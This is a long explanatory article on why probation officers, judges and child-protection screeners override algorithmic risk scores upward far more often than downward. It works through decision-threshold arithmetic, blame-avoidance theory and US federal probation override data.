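# Fear of blame and algorithmic risk scores: why officials raise predicted harm more often than they lower it

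## Risk scores, overrides and the two ways to be wrong

Officials in many public services have to judge who is likely to do serious harm or to suffer it. A probation officer decides how closely to watch each person on a caseload. A judge decides who goes home before trial and who waits in jail. Child-protection screeners decide which telephone reports call for a visit, and police officers decide how much protection to offer after a domestic-violence complaint. Many agencies now give these officials a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to cause or suffer serious harm, based on a fixed formula or model. Illinois began using statistical forecasts in its parole decisions as early as 1933 (von Hirsch, 1972, *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons*).

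Risk scores are usually advisory. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, ten of which concerned risk tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. All ten emphasised that staff keep their discretion and may overrule the tool.

### One case, from form to supervision

Suppose a man named Daniel has served a prison sentence for fraud and is starting supervision in the US federal probation system. His officer fills in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a form with 15 items on criminal history, education and work, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitude to supervision. According to *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), the points add up to a total between 0 and 18, which falls into one of four bands: low (0–5), low/moderate (6–9), moderate (10–12) or high (13 and above).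 Daniel gets 4 points, which puts him in the low band.

People in higher risk bands do get arrested more often. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, followed 58,524 people for a year after their first assessment. Among those whose band officers left unchanged, police arrested 4 per cent of people in the low band, 11 per cent in low/moderate, 21 per cent in moderate and 32 per cent in high.

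Daniel's officer can confirm "low" or replace it. Suppose she has read in an old report that he once threatened a former partner, and she moves him to "high". This is an override, a human decision to replace the score's risk category with another. An override that raises the predicted risk, as hers does, is an uprating, and one that lowers it is a downrating. She has to justify the override in writing, and a supervising officer has to approve it.

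The final category determines what happens to Daniel next, and his four points no longer matter much. In the 2016 study, low-risk people whose rating officers left unchanged averaged 1.1 contacts a month with the probation service, counting both meetings with the person and calls to employers, relatives or treatment providers. Low-risk people whom officers had raised to "high" averaged 3.1, almost the same as people the tool itself had rated high.

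The officer made a discretionary override, one based on the official's own judgment of the individual case. If Daniel had served his sentence for a sex offence, she could have made a policy override, which written rules require or invite for a whole class of cases. Federal policy listed four such classes: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. But when Cohen and colleagues read the written reasons for 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, they found that 45 per cent rested on one of these policy grounds. Any study of why individual officers override scores has to separate the two kinds, because a policy override may reveal more about the people who wrote the rule than about the officer.

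Designers of these tools expect overrides to be rare. The manual for the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a Canadian and American tool, sets a ceiling of 10 per cent of cases. Its publisher, MHS, repeats this guideline in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*.

### From checklists to machine learning

Most risk-scoring tools in use are simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests and resemble Daniel's form, which an officer could total on paper. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on courts and parole boards and concludes that most deployed instruments use older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, which American judges see before they decide on pretrial release, has nine factors. Its developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded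 them to whole numbers so that staff could add them up. COMPAS, a commercial product known from debates about racial bias, has a partly secret formula, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also a weighted sum.

Machine learning, in which a computer searches historical data for the prediction rule that makes the fewest errors, is much less common here. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found one working example in crime prediction, a parole tool in Pennsylvania that combines the results of many decision trees. One reason may be that the inputs are few and simple (age, past convictions, pending charges, employment), so a more complex method has little to discover. Child protection has its own tools, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. Call screeners see the estimate when they decide whether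 to investigate.

An official who overrides any of these tools faces the same two possible errors, whatever mathematics lies behind the score.

### A thousand cases

A miss, or false negative, is a case treated as safe in which serious harm follows. An unneeded intervention, or false positive, is a case treated as dangerous in which no harm would have followed without intervention. The expected number of each depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the rate of violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5 per cent in most American jurisdictions.

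The table below uses invented round numbers within that range. Of 1,000 people, 40 would do serious harm if no one intervened. The tool flags 60 per cent of those 40 and 15 per cent of the other 960, and the official always follows the tool.

| | Serious harm would follow | No serious harm would follow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as dangerous | 24 (correctly flagged) | 144 (unneeded interventions) | 168 |
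| Treated as safe | 16 (misses) | 816 (correctly left alone) | 832 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 168 people treated as dangerous, 24 were dangerous, or one in seven. Before assessment, the odds that a given person will do serious harm are 40 to 960, or 1 to 24. The tool flags 60 per cent of dangerous people and 15 per cent of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 6. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it would have to be 24 for a flag to be right half the time in this population. Pollanen estimates that present tools reach between 2 and 6.

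Federal probation records show the same thing. In the 2016 study, only 8.7 per cent of people in the tool's highest category were arrested for a violent offence within a year. Supervision may explain part of this low rate, but probably not most of it.

Pollanen's result applies to human judgment as much as to formulas. Suppose officials raise the risk scores of 100 of the 832 people the tool called safe. If they choose no better than chance, they will catch about 2 of the 16 misses and add 98 unneeded interventions. To match even the tool's modest record of one in seven, they would have to catch 14 of the 16. An officer with good private information, such as a credible recent threat, might choose that well in a few cases, but doing so across a hundred would be much harder.

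Researchers usually grade these tools with a different number, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, pairing each of the 40 people who would do harm with each of the 960 who would not gives 38,400 pairs. The tool ranks the person who would do harm higher in 24 × 816 = 19,584 of them and lower in 16 × 144 = 2,304. In the other 16,512, both people are in the same category, and by convention a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore (19,584 + 8,256) ÷ 38,400, or about 0.73.

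That would be a respectable result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, and an older analysis of 68 studies that averaged 0.66 for offending in general and 0.72 for violent offending. A tool can score as well as most of its competitors and still be wrong about six of every seven people it flags, because AUC measures how well the tool ranks people and does not account for how rare the harm is. Plain accuracy is a worse guide, because a tool that classified all 1,000 people as safe would be right 96 per cent of the time and would miss all 40.

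AUC also doesn't show where to set the cutoff between the two rows. Lowering the cutoff turns some misses into justified interventions but adds many unneeded ones. How many unneeded interventions are worth accepting to avoid one miss is a question of values, and an official who is held responsible for misses may decide it differently than the public would.

### Why one error is easier to see

A real agency could never complete the top row of that table. Most of the 16 misses come to light. Each has a victim and a file naming whoever rated the person low risk, and often there is a newspaper story and an inquiry. MHS notes that the use of professional judgment and overrides can come under scrutiny after "tragic and violent events". The 144 unneeded interventions leave no such evidence. If a judge jails all 168 flagged people, none of them can attack anyone in the street, and nobody could tell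 from the records the 24 who would have from the 144 who would not. Supervision in the community reveals a little more, since a supervised person can still offend. But when Daniel gets through a year of tripled contacts without an arrest, his officer may conclude that the contacts worked, and nobody can show her that he would have avoided arrest without them.

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, described this difference in The New York Review of Books in March 1969, during a debate over whether American judges should be able to jail defendants on a prediction of future crime. His example was a psychiatrist deciding whether to confine a mental patient. He wrote that the psychiatrist's working rule becomes "When in doubt, don't let him out," because the psychiatrist almost never hears about the confined patients who would have been harmless, but hears about the wrongly released ones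 from the headlines.

Dershowitz supported the point with figures on two judges in Washington. The stricter judge detained 144 of 285 defendants, and 12 of those released faced new charges before trial. The more lenient judge detained 46 of 226, and 16 of those released faced new charges. He took this to mean that almost a hundred extra detentions had prevented about four crimes. The rates look worse for the stricter judge. About 9 per cent of released defendants faced new charges in both courtrooms, so the extra detentions had hardly made the released group any safer. Two judges are a tiny sample, and their caseloads may have differed.

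Statisticians now call the underlying difficulty the selective labels problem, because officials' decisions select which outcomes can be observed. It affects the tools too, because a model trained on past cases learns how often harm occurs among people whose outcomes were observed, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains. That rate may differ from the rate among everyone with the same characteristics. Methods for filling in the missing outcomes exist, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all of them depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

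Outside events occasionally reveal the hidden errors. In 1966 the US Supreme Court's decision in Baxstrom v. Herold led to the release of many patients whom psychiatrists had called dangerous, and follow-up studies found that very few did what the psychiatrists had predicted. Dershowitz proposed producing such evidence on purpose, by having judges choose whom to detain and then releasing a random half of those chosen. This would have measured how often detention was unnecessary, but it would have put the public at risk.

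Researchers were slow to count this error as well. Von Hirsch complained in 1972 that studies of prediction tables tended to report how many future offenders were correctly identified and to leave out how many people were wrongly labelled. He allowed that this does no harm in some settings. An army with plenty of recruits, for example, can turn away some suitable men and still fill its ranks. But someone wrongly predicted to commit a crime can lose years of freedom.

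The difference in visibility could push officials towards caution in two ways, which Dershowitz did not separate. Officials may fear being blamed if a miss comes to light. Even without this fear, an official who learns only about misses will come to think that the tool and their own past leniency let too many dangerous people through, and will become stricter in good faith.

### Automation bias, and the question about blame

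Much of the public worry about risk scores concerns the opposite failure, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Green divides it into errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. He cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

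An officer with a strong automation bias would have left Daniel at "low". If that bias governed this kind of work, officials would rarely override scores in either direction, and their typical mistake would be to trust a low score and miss a real danger. Courts don't usually show this pattern. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release in order to detain, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores. An office could still show both automation bias and a tendency to raise scores, if staff accept every "high" without a second look and doubt only the "lows".

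Officials who override a risk score mostly raise it. In federal probation, about 98 per cent of overrides were upward. Fear of blame would explain this, but so would several other things. Written rules move whole classes of people into higher categories. Three-quarters of federal cases start in the two lowest categories, where there is more room to rise than to fall. Some officers raise a category because electronic monitoring or collecting fines adds work to a case. Others may know something the form does not ask about, or may sincerely believe that one miss is worse than a hundred unneeded interventions. Counting overrides cannot separate these explanations, because each predicts more increases than decreases. To measure how much fear of blame contributes, researchers need situations in which an official's exposure to blame changes while the cases stay the same.

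## How blame lowers the point at which an official acts

An official who fears blame for failing to prevent harm can be expected to intervene at a lower probability of harm than one who doesn't. The probability above which an official intervenes is the action threshold, and a short calculation shows how far blame can move it. The calculation also shows that an official who can point to a low score may leave alone someone she would have treated as dangerous if she had no score.

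### The threshold without blame

Let p be the probability that serious harm will follow if the official does nothing. A miss costs M and an unneeded intervention costs F. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that intervention always prevents the harm. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of p × M. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because 1 − p is the chance that no harm would have followed anyway. Intervening is the cheaper choice when

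p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Suppose the public thinks one miss is as bad as 19 unneeded interventions, so that F = 1 and M = 19. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5 per cent. If 100 people each have a 5 per cent risk, intervening with all of them leads on average to 95 unneeded interventions, while intervening with none leads on average to 5 misses. Those 5 misses are as bad as 5 × 19 = 95 unneeded interventions, so the two choices are equally good.

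Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. They credit it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, whose 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considers doctors who can order a test first. Such a doctor has two thresholds. She should do nothing below the lower one, test between the two, and treat above the upper one. A probation officer often has a similar middle option, such as telephoning a former partner, but the calculations here leave it out.

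### Adding the official's own costs

Blame pressure is the personal harm an official can expect after a miss, through discipline, a lawsuit, press attacks or a lost reputation. It equals the chance that she will be blamed multiplied by how bad the blame would be for her. If an inquiry has a one in ten chance of naming her after a miss, and being named would be as bad for her as 800 unneeded interventions, her blame pressure is 80.

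Suppose this official is conscientious and counts the public's losses in full, but adds her own. A miss now counts as 19 + 80 = 99 times as bad as an unneeded intervention, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. She will accept up to 99 unneeded interventions to prevent one miss, compared with 19 at the public's threshold. An official who cared only about blame would intervene whenever there was any risk at all, because unneeded interventions would bring her no blame.

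Blame also makes an official's threshold depend less on how well an intervention works. Suppose supervision prevents only half the harm it is meant to. For the public, this halves the benefit of intervening and raises the threshold from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. Djulbegovic and colleagues' medical formulas likewise require a disease to be more probable to justify a less effective treatment. But if people blame the official only when she did nothing, intervening fully protects her from blame even when it fails to protect the victim, so her threshold rises only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. From her point of view, even a useless intervention would be worth ordering for anyone with a risk above about 1.2 per cent.

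### Why blame attaches mainly to misses

These results depend on blame adding more to M than to F. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) offers a general explanation for why it would. Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore look for scapegoats, pass difficult decisions to someone else, and sometimes give up discretion even when using it could bring them credit.

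A probation officer is not elected, but she works for people who are. The political scientists Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that elected officials who see performance data become more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data suggest poor performance, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*. In the formula, credit for correctly leaving someone alone would work like an extra cost of intervening, because the official would lose that credit by being needlessly strict. If she gets no such credit, nothing offsets the blame for a miss.

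Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) extends the argument from politicians to public organisations. It describes three ways of avoiding blame: managing how events are presented, arranging who is formally responsible, and designing operating routines that limit exposure. Risk scores can serve the last two, because an agency can shift some responsibility from its staff to the score, and a routine of raising doubtful cases leaves fewer misses for which anyone could be blamed. Hood also sees some value in blame, since it can help to establish who is responsible for what. A review published by the London School of Economics points out that he doesn't explain everything by blame, because officials and politicians also seek credit. His theory gives a reason to look for blame avoidance in override decisions, but it doesn't show how much of it there is.

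### When blame depends on the score

The analysis so far has assumed that a miss is equally bad for the official whatever the tool predicted. In practice, investigators will probably ask whether she followed the tool. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this possibility by giving a recommendation two effects. It gives the decision-maker information about the case, which changes her estimate of p. It also makes a mistake against the recommendation worse for her than the same mistake made in agreement with it. The second effect moves her threshold even if she has learned nothing new.

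A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, which is harder if she went against an algorithmic standard. People who assess American judges look at the reasoning in their written opinions, where a judge would probably have to explain a departure from an algorithm. The assessors also know how the case turned out, which may affect how they judge the reasoning (psychologists call this outcome bias). The penalties probably also depend on the direction of the departure. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice may annoy an insurer, but a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may end up in court.

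The table below adds this idea to the earlier example. The blame figures are invented, and only their order matters. An unneeded intervention counts as a loss of 1 throughout.

| Situation | Blame for a miss | Total cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's costs only | 0 | 19 | 5% |
| Official has no score | 80 | 99 | 1% |
| Official accepts a low score | 20 | 39 | 2.5% |
| Official lowers a high score | 180 | 199 | 0.5% |

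Suppose Daniel's officer reads about the old threat and puts the chance that he will seriously hurt someone at 3 per cent. By the public's standard of 5 per cent, he should stay in the low category. But her threshold after a low score is 2.5 per cent, so she raises his rating. If the tool had rated him high and she had still estimated 3 per cent, the public would have wanted her to lower the rating. She would have left it alone, because she lowers a high rating only when her estimate is below 0.5 per cent. Over many such decisions, officers would raise many ratings and lower almost none.

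Now suppose she puts his risk at 2 per cent. Without a score, she would treat him as dangerous, because 2 per cent is above her 1 per cent threshold. With a low score on file, she leaves him alone. The score gives her cover, which is the protection from blame that an official gains by following it. Cover and uprating can therefore come from the same fear. The low score removes some of the blame for a miss, so she is more lenient than she would be without it, but enough blame remains to keep her stricter than the public would like.

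An agency's override records may show that nearly all overrides are upward even when the tool has made its staff more lenient overall. To find out whether it has, a researcher needs to know what the same officials would have done without the score, and override records don't contain this.

### How strong the evidence has to be

In the thousand-person example, the two kinds of override become unequal. People with high scores had odds of 1 to 6 of doing serious harm, while the 832 people with low scores had odds of 16 to 816, or 1 to 51. To override a score, an official needs evidence strong enough to move these odds past her threshold.

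The low score corresponds to odds of 1 to 51. The public's threshold of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, so evidence must multiply the odds by 51 ÷ 19, or about 2.7, to justify raising the score. The official's threshold of 2.5 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 39, so she needs a factor of only about 1.3, which a vague remark in an old report might provide.

Lowering a high score is much harder. Reassuring evidence has to divide the odds by about 3.2 (19 ÷ 6) to meet the public's standard and by about 33 (199 ÷ 6) to meet the official's. Pollanen estimated that present risk tools reach likelihood ratios of only 2 to 6, so the official would need a fact far more informative than the score. Proof that the tool had scored the wrong man's file might be enough, but a steady job and a supportive family probably would not.

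In the same example, risk scores change the official's decisions only if accepting a low score also reduces her blame. Suppose she knows nothing about anyone beyond the score. Without a tool, each of the 1,000 people has a 4 per cent risk, which is below the public's threshold but above her threshold of 1 per cent, so she treats all of them as dangerous. If she receives scores but faces the same blame as before, the risk for the 832 people with low scores falls to 1.9 per cent, which is still above her threshold, so she still treats everyone as dangerous. If accepting a low score also reduces her blame, her threshold rises to 2.5 per cent and she leaves those 832 people alone. Real officials see differences between cases, so the change would be more gradual.

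McLaughlin and Spiess reach a less favourable conclusion about such effects in their main model, where the decision-maker and the tool's designer start with the same view of how bad each mistake is. Any extra penalty for disagreeing with the tool then makes decisions worse, because the decision-maker stops acting on what only she knows. A judge may see in court that a defendant is safer than his score suggests and jail him anyway. If the penalty is large enough, she will depart from the recommendation only when she is certain, and decisions may be worse than with no recommendation. But they add that the effect can be beneficial if the two sides disagreed from the start about how bad each mistake is. An official under pressure from blame is in that position. The protection from blame that a low score gives her moves her threshold from 1 to 2.5 per cent, closer to the public's 5 per cent, while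 the extra blame for lowering a high score moves it further away.

In their model, a lenient recommendation makes the decision-maker more lenient because needless strictness becomes worse for her, whereas in the table it does so because a miss becomes less bad for her. Unless she already faced some blame, their decision-maker would never be stricter after a low score than the public wants. The model therefore explains why officials follow scores, but it explains why they raise low ones only if they already fear blame.

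McLaughlin and Spiess also show that a decision-maker might behave this way without any outside threat. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and an official may judge gains and losses against the result of following the score. Suppose she counts those losses double. With F = 1 and M = 19, her threshold rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent after a low score and falls to about 2.6 per cent after a high score. Both shifts are a factor of two in odds. Such loss aversion would make officials reluctant to override in either direction, so it could not by itself explain why most overrides are upward.

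### What would reverse these results

Excess uprating disappears if intervening takes up enough of the official's time. Suppose she values the time each intervention takes, needed or not, at 1. Her threshold after a low score becomes (1 + 1) / (1 + 39), or 5 per cent, which is what the public wants. If she values the time at 3, the threshold rises to 10 per cent and she leaves alone some people the public would want her to watch. There is some evidence that workload influences child-protection staff in this way. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision Making* (Gibbs et al., 2025), a review of research on neglect cases, found that high caseloads and stress might lead staff to give neglect a lower priority. An overloaded office may therefore show little uprating even if its staff are very afraid of blame.

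Paperwork, such as the written justification and approval that federal overrides need, discourages officials from moving the score in either direction. McLaughlin and Spiess find that a fixed burden of this kind makes people follow recommendations more, sometimes even when they know that a recommendation is wrong. A form with a burden of 0.5 would make both changes harder, raising the official's threshold for uprating from 2.5 to 3.75 per cent and lowering her threshold for downrating from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent.

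Approval could have the opposite effect on downrating if it also spreads the blame. If a supervisor's signature removed 160 of the officer's 180 units of blame for lowering a high score, her threshold would return to 2.5 per cent. But the supervisor would face a similar calculation when deciding whether to sign.

A low score gives an official cover only if accepting it is safer for her than deciding without a score, and it may not be. After a death, an inquiry could accuse her of relying mechanically on a computer instead of using the judgment the agency employs her for. If a miss after accepting a low score brought 120 units of blame instead of 20, her threshold for acting would fall to about 0.7 per cent, below the 1 per cent she would use without a score, so she would be harder on a person with a low score than on an unscored person she considered equally risky.

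Evidence is mixed on whether following a machine protects people from blame. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, cite a laboratory study suggesting that people can shift blame for bad outcomes more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to another person. But they also report that observers often judge professionals who use decision-support systems more harshly, especially after a mistake. They warn that staff may remain responsible for decisions over which they have less and less real influence. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) proposes that some people underuse good advice partly because they don't want others to see them relying on a machine, even when they face no threat of punishment. It cites evidence that people under-report how much they use AI.

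An agency's review policy could also change which officials are protected from blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff who have to work quickly, and that reviewers should examine decisions that agree with the system as well as those that don't. If such a policy set blame at 80 in all cases, the threshold would be 1 per cent after any score. Downrating would become easier, as intended, but so would uprating, because a low score would no longer protect officials as it used to. To reduce uprating, the agency would also have to reduce the total amount of blame.

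### Other explanations for uprating

A low threshold does not show that an official fears blame. An official might have a threshold of 1 per cent because they count a miss as 19 times as bad as an unneeded intervention and add 80 units for the blame it would bring. Another might fear no blame but believe that a miss is as bad as 99 unneeded interventions, which is a reasonable view if a miss means a dead child and an unneeded intervention means an unwelcome visit. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the calculated ones, and suggest that this may be partly because the calculations ignored the decision-maker's own values. A gap between what officials do and what a formula recommends is therefore weak evidence of blame.

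We can distinguish fear of blame from sincere values by observing how an official's decisions change when she is more or less exposed to blame. Sincere values should produce the same decisions whether or not the press is watching, and whether she decides alone or as one of five people who sign. Fear of blame should weaken when nobody can trace the decision to her. Anticipated guilt is harder to distinguish from values, because it also persists when the decision is anonymous. Another test is to compare cases with and without a score. If officials use a higher threshold after a low score than they would without one, even when they believe the risk is the same, then values alone can't explain their decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright's study of bail decisions as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

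Officials may also have information that the tool lacks. When harm is rare, this information can lead them to raise more ratings than they lower. Imagine 100 people with a low score and an average risk of 2 per cent. Their officer learns that 4 of them have recently made credible threats, which puts the risk for those 4 at 26 per cent and for the other 96 at 1 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent, so the tool's estimate for the group was correct. But the officer now has 4 people to raise and nobody to lower, since the other 96 are already in the lowest category. An excellent officer with no fear of blame could therefore raise ratings much more often than lower them.

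Outcomes can help test whether officials raise scores because of private knowledge. If they do, the people they raise should do more harm than people with the same score whom they leave alone, unless the extra supervision prevents it. Adensamer and colleagues describe a study of child-abuse hotline workers who made sensible choices about which scores to overrule when their tool accidentally produced faulty ones. But *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites a 2024 finding that 90 per cent of judges in one setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Poor results don't prove that the judges feared blame, since they may have made honest mistakes or cared about something the algorithm didn't measure.

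Officials may also act at a lower probability because they expect a more severe harm. Most tools estimate how likely an event is, and many count an arrest for a minor offence the same as one for a grave offence. An official may agree with the tool that two people each have a 4 per cent chance of being arrested, but expect shoplifting from one and a killing from the other. If failing to prevent the killing would be 199 times as bad as acting needlessly, rather than 19 times, the threshold for that person falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, even without fear of blame. If severity explains the upratings, they should be concentrated among people who could do the worst harm, and should become less common if the agency adopts a tool that predicts only serious violence. Fear of blame would produce a similar pattern, because the worst crimes also attract the most publicity. The best way to distinguish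 the two explanations is to compare harms that are equally serious but likely to receive different amounts of attention.

Officials also raise risk ratings because written rules require it. Leaving these policy overrides out of the count doesn't rule out blame, because fear of blame may have led agencies to adopt the rules. Managers who fear a scandal involving a sex offender may require staff to raise the rating of every sex offender, and an officer who complies can cite the rule if criticized. To test for this, a researcher would have to check whether agencies adopted their rules after a public scandal or after new evidence about risk.

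An official could also have an ordinary threshold and overestimate p, the probability of harm, because she hears about misses but not about unneeded interventions. Accurate feedback about how people with low scores behave should correct this error, but it would do little to reassure an official who already knows the odds and fears blame for a single bad case.

Finally, people in the lowest category can only move up, which explains part of the imbalance between upward and downward overrides, but not all of it. Suppose federal probation officers picked cases at random, regardless of category, and moved each person to any of the other three categories with equal probability. Every override of a low rating would then be upward, as would two-thirds of overrides of low/moderate ratings and one-third of overrides of moderate ones. Since three-quarters of federal cases start in the two lowest categories,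 between 50 and 83 per cent of these random overrides would be upward, depending on how people are spread across the four categories. The actual figure is about 98 per cent. Something else must also be leading officers to raise ratings, and it should be clearest in the middle categories, where officers can move people either way.

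## Override records from probation and youth justice

When federal probation officers in the United States changed a moderate risk rating, they raised it 98 per cent of the time, although they could lower it by two steps and raise it by only one. Cohen and colleagues found this in the first assessments of 259,571 people, which officers in all 94 federal districts completed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the tool in 27,480 cases, or 10.6 per cent, which is slightly above the 10 per cent ceiling that some developers recommend and well above the 2 to 3 per cent that others prefer.

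The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Tool's category | Share of all cases | Officers raised | Officers lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.7% | 15.5% | not possible |
| Low/moderate | 37.8% | 9.5% | 0.13% |
| Moderate | 22.0% | 9.0% | 0.16% |
| High | 8.5% | not possible | 0.15% |

Officers were about a hundred times as likely to raise a low rating as to lower a high one. They lowered the rating of about one in 700 people whose rating could be lowered. About 99 per cent of all overrides raised the rating. With this mix of categories, 64 per cent would have done so if overrides had been random in the way described in the previous section.

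Officers usually raised the predicted risk even when no written policy called for an override. They filed 12,321 overrides under the policy on sex offences and 1,931 under the policies on violence, mental illness and young people with long records. Nearly all of these raised the predicted risk, as the policies intended. Officers filed the other 13,228 overrides as discretionary, and 98 per cent of those raised it too.

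The rules had more effect on how far people's ratings moved. When officers applied the sex-offence policy to someone with a low rating, they moved that person straight to high in 90 per cent of cases. When they used their own discretion, they moved three-quarters of low-rated people up a single step and only 13.5 per cent from low to high, as happened with Daniel.

Officers applied the sex-offence policy to almost everyone it covered. The study's figures imply that they overrode the tool for about nine in ten people supervised for a sexual offence, compared with 23 per cent for a violent offence and 6 per cent for a drug offence. The policy rested partly on a belief that general risk tools don't work for people convicted of sex offences. Later research found that the federal tool does predict their general and violent reoffending, and the courts have since tightened the policy. According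 to Cohen and colleagues, many officers also consider this group untreatable and want to "err on the side of caution".

### The reasons officers wrote down

Cohen and colleagues classified the reasons officers wrote for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. Officers could give more than one reason for each override. The most common was a drug or alcohol problem (25 per cent), followed by mental health (14 per cent), failure to comply with conditions (12 per cent) and a violent history or tendency (12 per cent). Electronic monitoring, past sex offending, criminal history and being new to supervision each appeared in 9 or 10 per cent.

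More than half of the reasons concerned things the form already measures. If Daniel's officer raised his rating because of his drug use, she would be counting it twice, since the form had already given him points for it. She might believe that the form gives addiction too little weight, and Cohen and colleagues think many officers did. A further 36 per cent of discretionary overrides cited sex offending, violence or mental illness, which officers should have recorded as policy overrides. The true number of discretionary overrides is therefore probably well below 13,228.

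These files mostly contain familiar risk factors rather than new facts, such as a recent threat. This is some evidence against the idea that officers usually raise ratings because they know something the form leaves out. However, an officer who writes "substance abuse" may know details that a checkbox can't record.

The recorded reasons do not include fear of blame, but officers would be unlikely to admit to it. They write these reasons for a supervisor who has to approve the change, and addiction is an acceptable reason whatever the officer's motive.

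### Whether officers predicted better than the tool

Cohen and colleagues checked both sets of ratings against arrests over the following two years. They counted arrests for any new felony or misdemeanour but left out breaches of supervision conditions. They calculated the AUC for the people whose ratings officers had changed, once with the tool's categories and once with the officers'.

| Kind of override | People | AUC with tool's category | AUC with officer's category |
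|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The officers' categories predicted arrests less well than the tool's for every kind of override. But most of the fall in AUC for sex offences came from officers putting 93 per cent of these people in the high category. About 89 per cent of the pairs that the AUC compares were therefore ties, which forced it close to 0.5. The policy discarded the tool's distinctions between these people, so the result is little evidence of how well an officer can judge an individual.

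The same arithmetic can make a good discretionary decision look bad. If an officer learns that ten people on her caseload, some rated low and some moderate, are planning attacks, she is right to move all ten to high. But everyone in the group then has the same rating, so the AUC within the group is 0.5. A better way to test whether officers choose well is to compare the people they raise with people who had similar scores but whom they did not raise.

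Cohen and colleagues collected the data for such a comparison. They matched people who received an override with people of similar score, age, sex, race and district who did not. The middle column below gives approximate figures from their regression results. The last column covers everyone with a discretionary override, including the few whose ratings were lowered.

| Tool's category | Rearrested, rating unchanged | Rearrested, rating overridden |
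|---|---|---|
| Low | about 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Low/moderate | about 17.5% | 20.6% |
| Moderate | about 27% | 29.3% |

Police arrested slightly more of the overridden people in each category. Their odds of arrest were 1.1 to 1.2 times those of the others, below the factor of 1.3 that was enough for the fearful official in the previous section. Her example concerned serious harm rather than any arrest, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but officers seem to have acted on weak evidence.

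Cohen and colleagues conclude, more harshly, that the officers' sense of danger was mistaken, because they report that overridden people had odds of rearrest about 60 per cent lower than "similarly situated" people. But their regression compares people in the same final category, so someone an officer moved from low to high is compared with someone the tool itself rated high. Among people with discretionary overrides to high, police arrested 22 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent of matched people whom the tool had put there. Officers did overstate the risk by moving people that far, but the people they moved were no safer than those they left in the original category.

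### Whether closer supervision hid the officers' skill

People whose risk level an officer raises also get more supervision, which may prevent some crime. An officer might correctly identify the most dangerous people among those with low scores, watch them closely and stop them from offending. Her overrides would then look mistaken because few of those people were arrested.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both the original and the adjusted categories. But both figures describe the same 27,480 people and the same arrests, so they had to be equal. If supervision had cut rearrests in this group from 30 to 15 per cent, the rate would be 15 per cent under both sets of categories.

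A better reply compares people in the same final category. In the 2016 federal study, people whom the tool rated low and officers raised to high had almost as many contacts with the probation service as people the tool rated high. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, similar supervision should have left them with similar arrest rates, but the rate was about 22 per cent for those the officers had raised and about 38 per cent for those the tool rated high. Supervision could explain the gap only if it worked much better on the people officers had raised.

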